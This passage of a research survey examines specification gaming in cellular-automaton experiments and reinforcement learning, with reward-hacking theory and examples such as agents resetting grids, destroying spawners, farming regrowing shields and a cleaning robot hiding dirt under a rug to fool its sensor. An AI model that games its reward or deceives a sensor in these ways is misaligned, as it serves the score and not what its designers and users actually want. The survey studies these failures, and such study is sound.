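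A student project at Swarthmore College in 2015 shows what happens without such an exclusion. Wolper and Abraham, in *Evolving Novel Cellular Automaton Seeds Using Computational Pattern Producing Networks (CPPN)*, hoped to evolve starting patterns that would lead to complex oscillators with long periods or to something like a glider gun. Small neural networks drew the patterns on a wrapping board of 20 by 20 cells. The researchers tried three scores in turn:

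| Score | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Time until the board stops changing | Small still lifes, sometimes with a few blinkers |
| The same, plus the final number of live cells | Bands that move up and down the board |
| Time until the board repeats every two ticks, minus a charge for live cells | A lone glider |

A single blinker keeps the board changing forever, so it gets the full first score. The moving bands exist only because the board wraps round, and Wolper and Abraham dismissed them as trivial despite their long period. A glider never falls into a two-tick cycle and has only five cells, so its third score is 1 − 5/800, or 0.994, while a pulsar can score at most 0.94. A lone glider was the best result in 47 of the 50 generations Wolper and Abraham recorded for this search.

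The degenerate result was observed in the first two cases, and it fits the definition of specification gaming well. The researchers had said what they wanted, the search scored highly without providing it, and they changed the score in response. They thought the glider was closer to their goal, but it was not a gun. The experiment was small, with only ten runs in the final comparison, five that selected for the third score and five that selected for unfamiliar starting patterns. In the first five, the best solution appeared within one or two generations, so finding the glider took very little optimisation. The search for unfamiliar patterns, which resembles the novelty rewards in Carle's Game, found pulsars and pentadecathlons but no gun.

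Wolper and Abraham also report that their evolved patterns lived significantly longer than random ones. They again measured lifetime as the time until a two-tick cycle began, so a glider that circled the board until the program stopped counted as long-lived.

### Measuring complexity

Entropy is a poor measure of complexity because it is highest for noise, a fact that the search for random-number generators had exploited. A 2005 search used a more careful measure, the variance of entropy across the grid. Its designers wanted four-state automata in which creatures would grow from many different starting boards, remain stable while moving, reproduce and repair themselves. The fitness function included none of these abilities. The designers hoped that maximising the variance would produce regions on the verge of chaos where life might thrive.

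This score is high only when a board has both quiet and busy regions, so it excludes two dull results. The variance is zero on a blank board, where entropy is zero everywhere, and close to zero on a board of noise, where entropy is high everywhere.

However, a degenerate pattern can maximise this formula too. Suppose the program divides the board into patches and measures the entropy of the cell states in each. With four states, a patch can have between 0 and 2 bits per cell. The variance reaches its maximum of 1 when half of the patches have 0 bits and half have 2. A board that was half blank and half random static would therefore get the highest possible score without containing any creatures. A regular tiling that used the four states equally could replace the static, since it also has 2 bits per cell. This weakness is theoretical, and it might be hard to find a rule that produces such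 a board from many random starts.

### A dull system that keeps evolving

Many researchers also want evolution to keep producing new things, as it has on Earth, not just complexity at one moment. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* describes this goal, open-ended evolution, as the ongoing production of novel, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity.

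In 2019 Arend Hintze built a simple system that he claimed met every requirement anyone had proposed for open-endedness. It runs on a grid but is not a cellular automaton. According to Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, each agent starts at the centre and follows the path encoded in its genome, a string of left, right and forward instructions. An agent earns points for every square it crosses, and more for squares that few others cross.

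Hintze measured complexity by the size of a genome after compression with a standard program, and diversity by the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another. Complexity grew exponentially and diversity also grew, but the agents only wandered about.

Both measures give high scores to long, aimless paths. A random string of *n* symbols, each drawn from a set of three, needs about *n* log₂ 3, or 1.58*n*, bits even after the best possible compression. A random walk of 10,000 steps therefore counts as ten times as complex as one of 1,000 steps. It also takes many edits to turn one long random walk into another, although the difference between them would not matter to someone watching.

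Hintze produced this result to show that the definitions were too weak. He concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly before pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. In the notes *Intrinsic evolution and open-endedness*, rivesunder accepts the demonstration and calls the system "rather boring".

Taylor rejects the conclusion and says that Hintze misread some of the requirements Taylor set out in 2015. He also thinks the system can only explore a space fixed in advance, because each gene directly represents an action and the world has no physics through which a combination of genes could take on a new meaning. Reaching a certain level of complexity is a different goal from innovating indefinitely. Tierra, an evolving population of computer programs, produced complex and diverse programs early on but nothing significantly new after that.

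*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* reports a stricter definition of open-endedness that would exclude Hintze's agents. Under this definition, an open-ended system must continually produce things that change the model of the system, so variation within a fixed model is not enough. This seems to describe what people want, but it would be difficult to use as a fitness function because someone has to write the model and decide when a new pattern no longer fits it.

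### Exploding patterns in Lenia

Endless growth returns in Lenia, which Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced in 2019 as a continuous relative of Life. Each cell holds a number *A* between 0 and 1. On every tick, the program takes a weighted average *u* of the surrounding cells, converts it to a growth rate and adds a small part of that to the cell, keeping the result between 0 and 1. The growth rate is

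*G*(*u*) = 2 exp(−(*u* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²)) − 1.

A cell grows when *u* is within about 1.18*σ* of *μ* and shrinks otherwise. Some settings produce smooth patterns that look like microscopic organisms, but these settings are hard to find because most random ones make the pattern disappear or spread across the whole board.

Some explosions start from empty space, which fills up by itself if *μ* is less than 1.18*σ*, because the growth rate is then positive at *u* = 0. Plantec and colleagues drew *μ* from between 0.05 and 0.5 and *σ* from between 0.001 and 0.2. If they drew evenly from both ranges, about one in six rules with a single growth function would fill empty space.

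Plantec and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search that rewarded patterns for moving as fast as possible in one direction. In Lenia the search was unstable and produced only exploding patterns. This may be why the search rewarded them: an expanding mass can shift its centre without anything travelling, much as HARLI's waves did in Carle's Game.

The exploding patterns were a degenerate result, but they did not exploit the score very well. They moved less successfully than the creatures that the same search found after the researchers changed the automaton. Gautier Hamon, one of the Flow-Lenia researchers, had also worked on a separate study that found robust moving creatures in ordinary Lenia using more elaborate methods, including gradient descent, a deliberate search for diversity and a curriculum of training tasks. The degenerate result was therefore probably due partly to a poor search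 as well as to the score.

### Conserving mass

One remedy would be to add penalties to the score for patterns that spread or die. Plantec and colleagues consider this difficult, since the program would constantly have to check whether a creature still existed and was still in one piece. Their alternative, first described in *Flow-Lenia* (2022), changes the automaton so that explosions are impossible.

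Flow-Lenia treats the number in each cell as an amount of matter. The quantity that was the growth rate in Lenia becomes an attraction *U*, and matter flows towards places where *U* is higher. Where matter is crowded, it also spreads out. With one kind of matter, the flow is

*F* = (1 − *α*)∇*U* − *α*∇*A*,

where ∇ gives the direction and steepness of the increase and *α* rises from 0 to 1 as the cell fills. The program moves each cell's matter along *F*, spreads it over a small square and divides it among the cells that the square covers. The shares always add up to the original amount, so the total never changes.

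Plantec and colleagues ran the same 105 random settings in Lenia and Flow-Lenia. Lenia produced mostly empty boards and explosions, while Flow-Lenia produced mostly compact, separate patterns. The simple evolutionary search that had failed in Lenia found creatures in Flow-Lenia that swam in a straight line, and others that made regular U-turns, squeezed past obstacles or followed a chemical trail to its source.

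Conserving mass doesn't make a pattern interesting, and some of the random patterns didn't move. It also limits reproduction, because a creature can multiply only by dividing itself or taking matter from others. In a world with total mass *M*, a creature of mass *m* can never have more than *M*/*m* full-sized copies, so it fails the condition that a replicator should be able to produce any number of copies.

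The 2025 experiments used that competition. Matter carried part of its own rule, so different species could share a board, and where two met, one could convert the other's matter. Plantec and colleagues set no fitness function. They added random mutations, ran the simulations for 500,000 steps and saw species spread, split into branches and die out. The number of species rose more slowly than the mutation rate, which they take as a sign of competition.

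Plantec and colleagues still needed a way to measure how much evolution had occurred. Their first measure adds up each surviving species' mass over time, so a large species that never changes keeps adding to the score. The second avoids this by counting only increases in a species' share of the total mass. Each increase is squared and multiplied by the total mass. They suggest that such measures could give the field a clear objective to optimise.

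An optimiser could also exploit the second measure, because it ignores decreases. Suppose that two species share a mass of 1,000 and swap between 40 and 60 percent shares on every step. One share rises by 0.2 each time, which adds 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 to the running total. If the swapping continued forever, the measured activity would keep rising although nothing new had evolved.

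## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the documented cases somebody actually ran an optimiser, but only four of the results are clear specification gaming.

| Case | Scored | Wanted | Found | Basis | Gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What would flourishing look like in Conway's Game of Life* | Live cells, density or lack of stillness | Something like flourishing | Gun, stripes, Karel's p177 | Argument | Would be |
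| Earle, Life | Live cells at each tick | A large population | Calm still lifes | Trained agents | No |
| Earle, Micropolis | Residents and variety of zones | A large city that grows like a real one | Dead-end roads without traffic | Trained agents | Unclear |
| Mahlau and colleagues | Live share minus changed share | A quick test for algorithms | A dense, nearly still board | Trained agents | No |
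| *Carle's Game*, speed | Movement of the centre of mass | Gliders and other spaceships | Waves, flickering cells, resets | Evolved agents | Yes |
| Carle's Game, novelty and prediction | A network's error, or its accuracy | Interesting patterns | Noise, or a lone glider | Tests by hand | Would be |
| *SafeLife 1.0*, no penalty | Task points | The task done without damage | Damaged green patterns | Trained agents | No, an omission |
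| *SafeLife 1.0*, penalty | Cells that differ from the start | Agents that leave things alone | Destroyed spawners | Trained agents | Yes |
| Majority task | Rows classified correctly | Coordination over long distances | Spreading blocks | Evolved rules | Doubtful |
| Majority task, fixed stopping time | The ring at the end of the run | A ring that settles | A flashing ring | Evolved rules | Yes |
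| Sipper and Tomassini | Entropy | Random numbers for simulation | Additive rules | Evolved rules | No |
| Lohn and Reggia | Growth, position, separate copies | Genuine replicators | Replicators, after inspection | Evolved rules | Expected, extent unknown |
| Wolfram | Lifetime, if finite | Long but finite lives | Intricate patterns that die | Evolved rules | No |
| Wolper and Abraham | Time until the board settles | Guns and long-period oscillators | Blinkers, moving bands, a glider | Evolved patterns | Yes |
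| Variance of entropy | Contrast between quiet and busy regions | Creatures that move and reproduce | Half blank, half static | Argument | Would be |
| Hintze | Compressed size and diversity | Proof that definitions are too weak | Aimless walkers | Evolved agents | No |
| Lenia | Distance travelled | Moving creatures | Explosions | Evolved patterns | Doubtful |

### Four routes to a high score

Some of these results, such as stripes, fields of still lifes and a glider circling an empty board, repeat something that works. Others keep growing, as a gun does on an infinite grid and as Lenia's explosions do until they run out of room. A larger group depends on a flaw in the measurement: the centre of mass jumps when cells cross a border, a dead spawner is penalised less than a busy one, and a road tile counts as access even if it leads nowhere. In the majority task, the tests were unrepresentative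 because either most of the rows were too easy or the program checked the ring only at a predictable moment. Several cases combine two mechanisms. For example, Wolper and Abraham's bands repeat, but they exist only because the board wraps round.

How a pattern reaches a high score affects how easily the score can be repaired. A flaw in a measurement usually has a specific fix once someone has found the flaw. Varying the stopping time got rid of the flashing rings, and conserving mass made Lenia's explosions impossible. Repetition is harder to exclude. Each time the thought experiment's designer considered a reward that would rule out one repetitive pattern, another took its place.

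### Why repetition recurs

Part of the reason is mathematical. If a metric scores each small group of neighbouring cells in an endless row and averages those scores along the row, some repeating row always gets the best possible average. *Generic Birkhoff Spectra* (2019) contains a short proof.

Suppose each live cell earns one point, and every three live cells in a row cost two. This score looks at three cells at a time, so someone reading along the row only has to remember the last two. They can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and each new cell leads from one pair to the next:

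```
00 → 00 or 01
01 → 10 or 11
10 → 00 or 01
11 → 10 or 11
```

Any row is therefore a walk on a graph with four points. A cycle is a walk that returns to its starting point without visiting any other point twice, and following it forever produces a short word repeated along the row. This graph has only six cycles:

| Repeated word | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 |
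| 0011 | 1/2 |
| 011 | 2/3 |
| 1 | −1 |

No row can average more than 2/3. Whenever a walk returns to a pair it has already visited, we can cut out a cycle and join the ends. Repeating this splits a long row into cycles and a leftover of at most three steps, which hardly affects the average. The row's score is then a weighted average of the scores in the table, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For example, the row that repeats 01101011 splits into 011, 01 and 011, and it averages 5/8. The 01 lowers the average, and replacing it with another 011 gives a row that averages 2/3.

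For cells with *s* states and a score computed from *r* cells at a time, some best cycle has length at most *s*^*r*. Gayral and Hoyrup (2026), in *Computable Ergodic Optimisation*, give an algorithm that finds the best average score and the words an optimal row may contain. In one of their examples, the pair 00 scores 0, the pair 11 scores *λ*, and 01 and 10 each score −1. The best row is all 0s if *λ* is negative and all 1s if it is positive. If *λ* is exactly 0, the two rows tie, but a program that receives *λ* only as increasingly accurate approximations can never confirm the tie.

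Ties also allow a best row that doesn't repeat. If the penalty for three live cells in a row is 1/3 of a point instead of two points, the words 1 and 011 both average 2/3. Both cycles pass through the pair 11, so a row can switch between them there in any order, even at random, without lowering its average. A slight change in the penalty would break the tie.

The result weakens when the score can depend on cells at any distance. According to Gayral and Hoyrup, a typical score still has a repeating optimum if the influence of distant cells fades quickly enough. If that influence can fade arbitrarily slowly, the typical optimum contains every possible word and so cannot repeat. *On the prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures* (2023) proves a version of the positive result for randomly chosen scores by showing that ignoring the most distant cells usually leaves the optimum unchanged.

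A long strip of Life board can also be treated as a row. If the strip is ten cells wide, each column counts as a single cell with 2^10 states. Three neighbouring columns are enough to check whether the middle one is stable, so some repeating pattern always achieves the highest density a still life can have on the strip. However, the graph of column pairs has 2^20 points, or about a million, and the pattern could in principle run for that many columns before repeating, which would make it too intricate for anyone to notice the repetition.

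The same argument applies to an agent's behaviour over time. Each possible state of a finite board can be treated as a point, and each possible edit as a step to the next state. If the automaton is deterministic and the reward depends only on the current board and the edit, repeating some cycle of edits forever earns the best long-run average reward. In Carle's Game, drawing a line and then resetting the grid is a repeatable cycle, though it may not be the best one. The argument doesn't cover novelty rewards, which depend on what the agent has seen before.

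There are less formal reasons too. When a score is summed over the board, a second copy of a good pattern adds as much as the first. Crowded boards also need careful arrangement to stay crowded. *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* (2026) reports that among random Life boards with more than 70 percent of cells live, the densest die almost at once and the rest fall rapidly to a very low density. Copying a small arrangement that is known to be stable is much easier than designing a large irregular one.

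### Where the argument stops

Joining the ends of a row is easy because only a few cells have to match. A patch of a two-dimensional board has to match its neighbours along its whole border, which gets longer as the patch grows, so the cycle argument fails in two dimensions.

The counterexamples use Wang tiles, which are squares with coloured edges. Touching edges must match in colour, and tiles cannot be rotated. In 1966 Robert Berger presented a set that can cover the plane but never in a repeating pattern, as *On the geometry of ground states and quasicrystals for lattice systems* (2008) recounts. His set had more than 20,000 tiles, according to Miękisz and Taati's *Quasicrystalline Gibbs states in 4-dimensional lattice-gas models with finite-range interactions* (2025). He used it to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether that set can cover the plane. Raphael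 Robinson later found a non-repeating set of only 56 tiles, and Robert Ammann found one of 16.

One way to score an arrangement of the tiles is to subtract one point for every pair of neighbours that do not match. Miękisz (2018), in *Stable Quasicrystalline Ground States*, does this with Robinson's tiles, using energy in place of lost points. A perfect tiling scores 0. A pattern that repeats every *p* cells in both directions has at least one mismatch in each *p*-by-*p* block, so its average score per cell is at most −1/*p*². Every repeating pattern therefore scores below the optimum.

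A repeating pattern can score almost as well as a perfect tiling. If a *p*-by-*p* patch of a perfect tiling is repeated, mismatches can occur only where copies meet. Each block then has at most 2*p* mismatches, so the average score per cell is at least −2/*p*. With *p* = 1,000, the loss is at most 0.002 points per cell. An optimiser that found a large enough patch could therefore gain little by searching further.

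A tiling can also be the history of a cellular automaton. With Ammann's tiles, the neighbours to the left and above leave at most one tile that fits. Miękisz and Taati use this to define a one-dimensional automaton with 17 states, one for each tile and a blank for places where no tile fits. Suppose the score is the fraction of cells that are not blank. On an infinite row, a perfect score is possible, but only if the history never repeats. A ring must eventually repeat a state, and a repeating history without blanks would be a repeating tiling, which these tiles cannot form, so a blank has to appear. Blanks never disappear and spread by one cell per tick, so the whole ring eventually becomes blank.

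*Physics of glassy systems* notes the same obstacle in two dimensions, where these 16 tiles can't be matched perfectly on any board that wraps around. None of the scores people have tried in cellular automata is known to have a non-repeating optimum of this sort, and stripes are one solution to Life's density problem. Optimal patterns often repeat, but a designer can't assume they will.

### Growth on infinite and finite boards

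Endless growth needs an endless grid, because a board of *N* cells limits the population to *N*.

An undisturbed automaton on a finite board must also eventually repeat itself, because there are only 2^*N* possible configurations and each always has the same successor. Every run therefore produces new configurations until one recurs, and then loops.

This limit can be irrelevant in practice. A 10-by-10 board has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible states, and a computer running a million ticks per second would need about 4 × 10^16 years to go through them all. Actual runs usually loop much sooner. *Counting Short Trajectories in Elementary Cellular Automata using the Transfer Matrix Method* (2025) explains that simple rules should enter their loops quickly, while chaotic and complex rules take longer.

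An agent's edits remove the guarantee, because the same board can then have different successors.

### Are the patterns optimisers?

A high score does not by itself make a pattern an optimiser. Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar try to make two of Flint's measures precise.

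A pattern *p* sits on a board that may contain other things, called the context *c*. By default, the context leaves a one-cell margin clear around the pattern. The combined board is *c*(*p*). A property *P* is any set of boards, such as all boards with a glider in the top left quarter.

- A pattern *p* is robust for *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every *c* in *C*, the board that starts as *c*(*p*) reaches *P* at some tick.
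- A pattern *p* is retargetable for a set of goals if there is a set of contexts *C* such that, for each goal *P*, a small change to *p* gives a pattern that is robust for *P* within *C*.

An eater is robust within contexts that contain only gliders it can absorb, because the board always ends up with only the eater. Krakovna and Kumar compare a block to a bottle cap, which stays as it is until something disturbs it, and a glider to a satellite that does not return to its orbit once knocked off course.

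The definition of robustness is easy to satisfy if the target is large or the contexts are few. For example, every pattern is robust if the target is the set of all boards. The post leaves open how to measure the size of a target, a context set or a change. It originally counted the empty board as an optimising system, since a few stray cells soon die there. Krakovna and Kumar withdrew this claim because any finite pattern passes the same test if the stray cells are far enough away.

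By this standard most of the degenerate patterns are fragile. One extra live cell beside a block destroys everything in four ticks:

```
start    tick 1   tick 2   tick 3   tick 4
. . .    . # .    . # .    . # .    . . .
# # #    # . #    # . #    . # .    . . .
# # .    # . #    . . .    . . .    . . .
```

The default margin rules out a cell that close, so a context would have to cause the damage another way, for example with a glider. Stripes are no safer. Deleting one cell from a large field of stripes kills the cell's two neighbours on the next tick, and the stripe keeps unravelling in both directions. On the fifth tick, the stripes on either side start to lose cells too.

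Self-copying patterns can be just as delicate. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) tests rules in three stages: it looks for growing numbers of separate patterns, repeats the test over a longer run, and then damages the parent. In the paper, a HighLife replicator that had produced eight patterns on an empty grid produced no copies after losing a single cell.

The block-spreading rules from the majority task are more robust. Almost any starting row leads to a ring of all 0s or all 1s, so if we extend the definition to rings, the rules are robust for the property "all cells are equal", but not for the property the designers wanted, "all cells show the original majority".

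A gun is retargetable because rotating it sends its gliders into a different quarter of the board. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability may conflict with robustness, since anything in the surroundings that made the same small change would also redirect the pattern, but they leave the question open.

In most of these cases, the search procedure is far easier to retarget than the pattern it finds. A user of Carle's Game can replace the reward wrapper and run the same evolutionary search for something else. The goal-directed part is therefore usually the search or the agent, and the resulting pattern may be as easy to break as any other in Life.

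### What differs between the cases

Continuous editing affected which kind of degenerate solution won. When the search chose only the starting pattern, it found objects, such as gliders, blinkers and moving bands. Agents that could keep acting tended to find behaviours, such as resetting a grid or hunting down spawners. Earle's Life agents are an exception, since they could act at every tick but still built objects that needed no upkeep.

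Whether the optimiser learned or evolved seems to matter less. Three of the four clear cases came from evolution and one from reinforcement learning, but researchers have used evolution more often on automata, so the difference means little. The categories also overlap, since Davis scored his agents with a step-by-step reward, as in reinforcement learning, but improved them by evolution.

A foreseen failure, unlike an observed one, reveals a weakness in the score that a real agent may never exploit. The thought experiment's designer worried about a glider gun, whereas agents that had the same reward but could add only one cell per tick filled the board with still lifes.

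Researchers sometimes expect the failures they observe. *Carle's Game* reports that, "perhaps unsurprisingly", the agents found "surprising and unintended strategies". Researchers who expect a failure often block it in advance, as Wolfram did when he gave immortal patterns a fitness of zero. His experiment therefore doesn't show the failure, even though the score had a real weakness without that rule.

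### Which failures people report

Researchers are more likely to describe a failure if it is striking. They usually give only a sentence to an agent that learns nothing, but write more about one that earns reward by wiping the grid. *Carle's Game* illustrates its three exploits with pictures, but mentions only in passing that some preliminary runs never found a moving pattern.

Bagnoli, Sellami and colleagues (2026), in *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, report a less memorable kind of failure. Their agents move around a board and try to bring it to a chosen density. Each agent counts the live cells in the three-by-three square around it and sets the middle cell live or dead. Learning strengthens whichever choice brings the next count closer to the target.

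The agents came close to the target on a board that changes only when an agent edits it, but Life was much harder. With targets of 1 to 3 percent, which Life can sustain without help, a single agent always drove the board to extinction. Several agents together kept the board alive during training, but it died out when they applied the rule they had learned. They could not learn what to do in an empty square, because a lone live cell dies on the next tick, so the choice made no difference.

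Bagnoli and colleagues got their highest density by giving the agents a target they could not reach, a board with every cell live. Even then, 20 agents on a 100-by-100 board reached a density of only 6 percent, compared with 50 percent for stripes. This isn't gaming, because the agents fell far short of the target and found no trick.

If many failures like this go unpublished, the known cases exaggerate how often an optimiser that disappoints its designer has exploited the score. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a designer may fix a small exploit and hardly mention it. The flashing rings appear only in two footnotes, and Lohn and Reggia did not say how many of the winners they rejected had exploited the fitness function. The published cases do not show which bias is larger, so the proportion that involve gaming is not an estimate of how often gaming happens.

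## Comparison with specification gaming in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers have worked out mathematically when a higher score can accompany a worse result, and their analysis also applies to cellular automata on finite grids. They have far more examples of specification gaming than the cellular-automaton literature does, including recent ones from language models.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

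A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions, and its value under a reward is the total discounted reward it can expect to collect. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy with the "true" reward, meaning one that captures what the designer wants. (The conference version has "Gaming" in its title.) Write *J*₁ for a policy's value under the proxy and *J*₂ for its value under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has two policies, *π* and *π*′, for which

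*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

Switching from policy *π* to policy *π*′ can raise the score while making the result worse. If no two policies available to the agent have this property, the rewards are unhackable.

Suppose a designer wants gliders in flight on a wrapping 100-by-100 Life board but rewards the agent for the number of live cells. One of the agent's two policies builds a Gosper gun with an eater, and the other fills the board with stripes.

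| Policy | Live cells (proxy) | Gliders (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Gun and eater | about 110 | about 13 |
| Stripes | 5,000 | 0 |

Switching from the gun to the stripes raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the designer instead scored the number of cells that change on each tick, the two rewards would be equivalent, because both would rank the gun first. If the designer gave every non-empty board a score of 1, the proxy would be trivial, because both policies would earn the same score.

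With only two policies, every unhackable proxy is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. This contradicts a theorem in the original paper, according to which any finite set of genuinely different policies allows an unhackable proxy that is neither. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition on the policies' visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If each policy's counts are treated as the coordinates of a point, the points must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the corrected theorem does not apply to sets of two policies.

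With three policies, a proxy can safely ignore some differences. Suppose the designer wants at least one gun, which is worth 1, but scores the agent on population. The agent can leave the board empty, build one gun or build two, which gives populations of 0, 110 and 220. The true values are 0, 1 and 1, so a larger population never means a worse board.

The pair of reward functions becomes hackable if the agent can randomise. Building two guns with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise gives an expected population of 132, more than the 110 of a single gun, but a true value of only 0.6.

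Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial or they are equivalent. The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception. The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of its visit counts. The result still holds when only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy are considered, because that set contains enough small variations for the proof to work.

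The definition is very strict, as the gun example shows. An agent that keeps increasing its expected population ends up building two guns for certain, which is as good as one by the designer's standard. The two measures count as hackable only because of a gamble the agent might pass through on the way. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Nearly every simple score is hackable in this sense, so the theorem can't explain why agents exploited the speed reward in Carle's Game but not some other score. The policies that the search is likely to find matter more.

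A search like Toggle's, which chooses a starting pattern and then stops, has only finitely many options if it never randomises its choice. Safe, non-trivial proxies exist for such a search, but the proof gives no reason to expect them to be easier to compute than the designer's real goal.

### Goodhart's law

The usual wording of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

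- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for the noise in the score.
- **Extremal:** the proxy reaches values far from those at which it tracked the goal.
- **Causal:** an intervention changes the proxy without the matching change in the goal.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with goals of its own takes advantage of the proxy.

Endless growth fits the extremal kind well. A small shift in the centre of mass of a Lenia pattern may mean that a creature is moving, but a very large one may mean that the pattern is exploding.

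Repetition is a poor example of the extremal case, though it resembles one. The cycle argument applies to any score that sums local contributions along a row, even one that measures the designer's goal perfectly. A repetitive optimum is therefore not in itself evidence of a gap between the proxy and the goal.

Flaws in measurement mostly belong with the causal kind. When HARLI resets the grid, it changes the measured position of the centre of mass but nothing that Davis cared about. The destruction of spawners in SafeLife is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In a cobra effect, an agent given an incentive based on a metric finds a cause of that metric that the designer had ignored or treated as constant. In SafeLife, spawners are one cause of changed cells, and the agent can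 shut them down.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify cobra effects as adversarial because the agent has its own goals. A SafeLife agent has no goals before training, so it is debatable whether it counts as an adversary or as the designer's tool.

Unrepresentative tests partly fit the regressional category. Suppose that the real accuracy of majority rules has a standard deviation of two percentage points, and that luck on 100 test rows adds about as much variation. If both are normally distributed, about half of a top rule's lead over the average is luck. Mitchell and her colleagues saw a similar effect in their early tests on a small, fixed set of rows. Their mostly easy rows fit the category less well, because block-spreading rules did poorly on hard rows from the start, so optimisation did not break a link that had once held.

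### When more optimisation starts to hurt

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy may raise the true reward at first and then lower it. The visit counts an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

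In a toy example, an agent chooses on every tick to display stripes, a gun or an empty board. Its possible policies form a triangle, in which each point represents the share of time given to each option. The proxy reward is 2 for stripes, 1 for a gun and 0 for an empty board, while their true values are 1, 3 and 0. The agent starts by showing each for a third of the time.

| Stage | Stripes | Gun | Empty | Proxy | True reward |
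|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Edge of the triangle | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent can raise the proxy fastest by replacing empty boards with stripes, and this also raises the true reward. Once no empty boards are left, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing the gun, which lowers the true reward.

The remedy is to stop early, at a point that depends on an upper limit *θ* on the angle between the two rewards. The angle ignores any part of a reward that is the same for every policy. Karwowski and colleagues show that the agent should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin *θ* times the largest gain possible in any direction. Beyond that point, some reward within the angle *θ* of the proxy would start to fall.

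In the example, the true angle is about 71 degrees, so the threshold is sin 71°, or 0.95. The second leg gains half as much per unit of movement as the first, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the agent at the edge, where the true reward is highest on this path. This reward is still well below the 3 the agent would get by showing the gun all the time. If the designer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 25 degrees, the threshold would be 0.42 and the agent would continue to the end. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have lost a sixth of the available reward.

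Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares that an agent walked around. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rewards were random, so this figure does not estimate how often a designer's proxy would fail. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment.

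Early stopping would be hard to use in Life because even a small board has so many states that an agent's visit counts would have to be estimated by rough sampling. Early stopping also helps only if an agent does something good before it does something bad. In the successful majority-task run that Crutchfield and his colleagues traced, accuracy on hard rows rose from generation to generation. Nothing in Davis's account suggests that CARLA or HARLI made gliders before they learned to make waves.

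### Similar exploits outside automata

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. Researchers contributed 16 of them first-hand, and the others come from public accounts. The section on reward hacking separates flawed rewards, which a designer fixes by changing what earns reward, from environments with too few constraints, which a designer fixes by repairing the environment. Some cases could go in either group.

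A case from the video game StarCraft II closely resembles HARLI's waves and resets. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their energy shields. One type of enemy could regrow its shields, so the agents repeatedly attacked it and let it recover. In both cases, the agent earns reward for a change, waits for or causes its reversal, and earns the reward again. SafeLife's method of deducting points when a gain is undone would remove this incentive.

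Agents trained to play hide-and-seek exploited unlimited space, as growing patterns do in Life. In an early version, the playing area had no boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. The fitness function measured the output for only two milliseconds. Evolution produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and these were steady enough to score well over that period. The flashing rings in the majority task likewise had to be correct only during the measurement.

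Dharna and colleagues also recall Karl Sims's virtual creatures from 1994, which evolution selected for the horizontal speed of their centre of mass. Some evolved into tall towers that fell over. Davis's speed reward used nearly the same measurement and had the same basic weakness.

### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built an environment with a deliberate loophole. Unlike a cellular automaton, it changes only when the robot acts. The robot cleans a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts squares that look clean, including covered ones. The true reward is the number of pieces of dirt that reach the bin.

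Osei first checked the loophole with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered dirt and always got the maximum sensor reading of 24, with nothing in the bin. The other delivered dirt to the bin as intended, averaging 3.6 deliveries and a reading of 23.9, so the sensor readings barely differed between the two policies.

An agent trained only on the sensor's reward also learned to cover dirt. For a second agent, Osei subtracted 2 points each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still holding dirt. This agent also learned from recorded examples of genuine cleaning.

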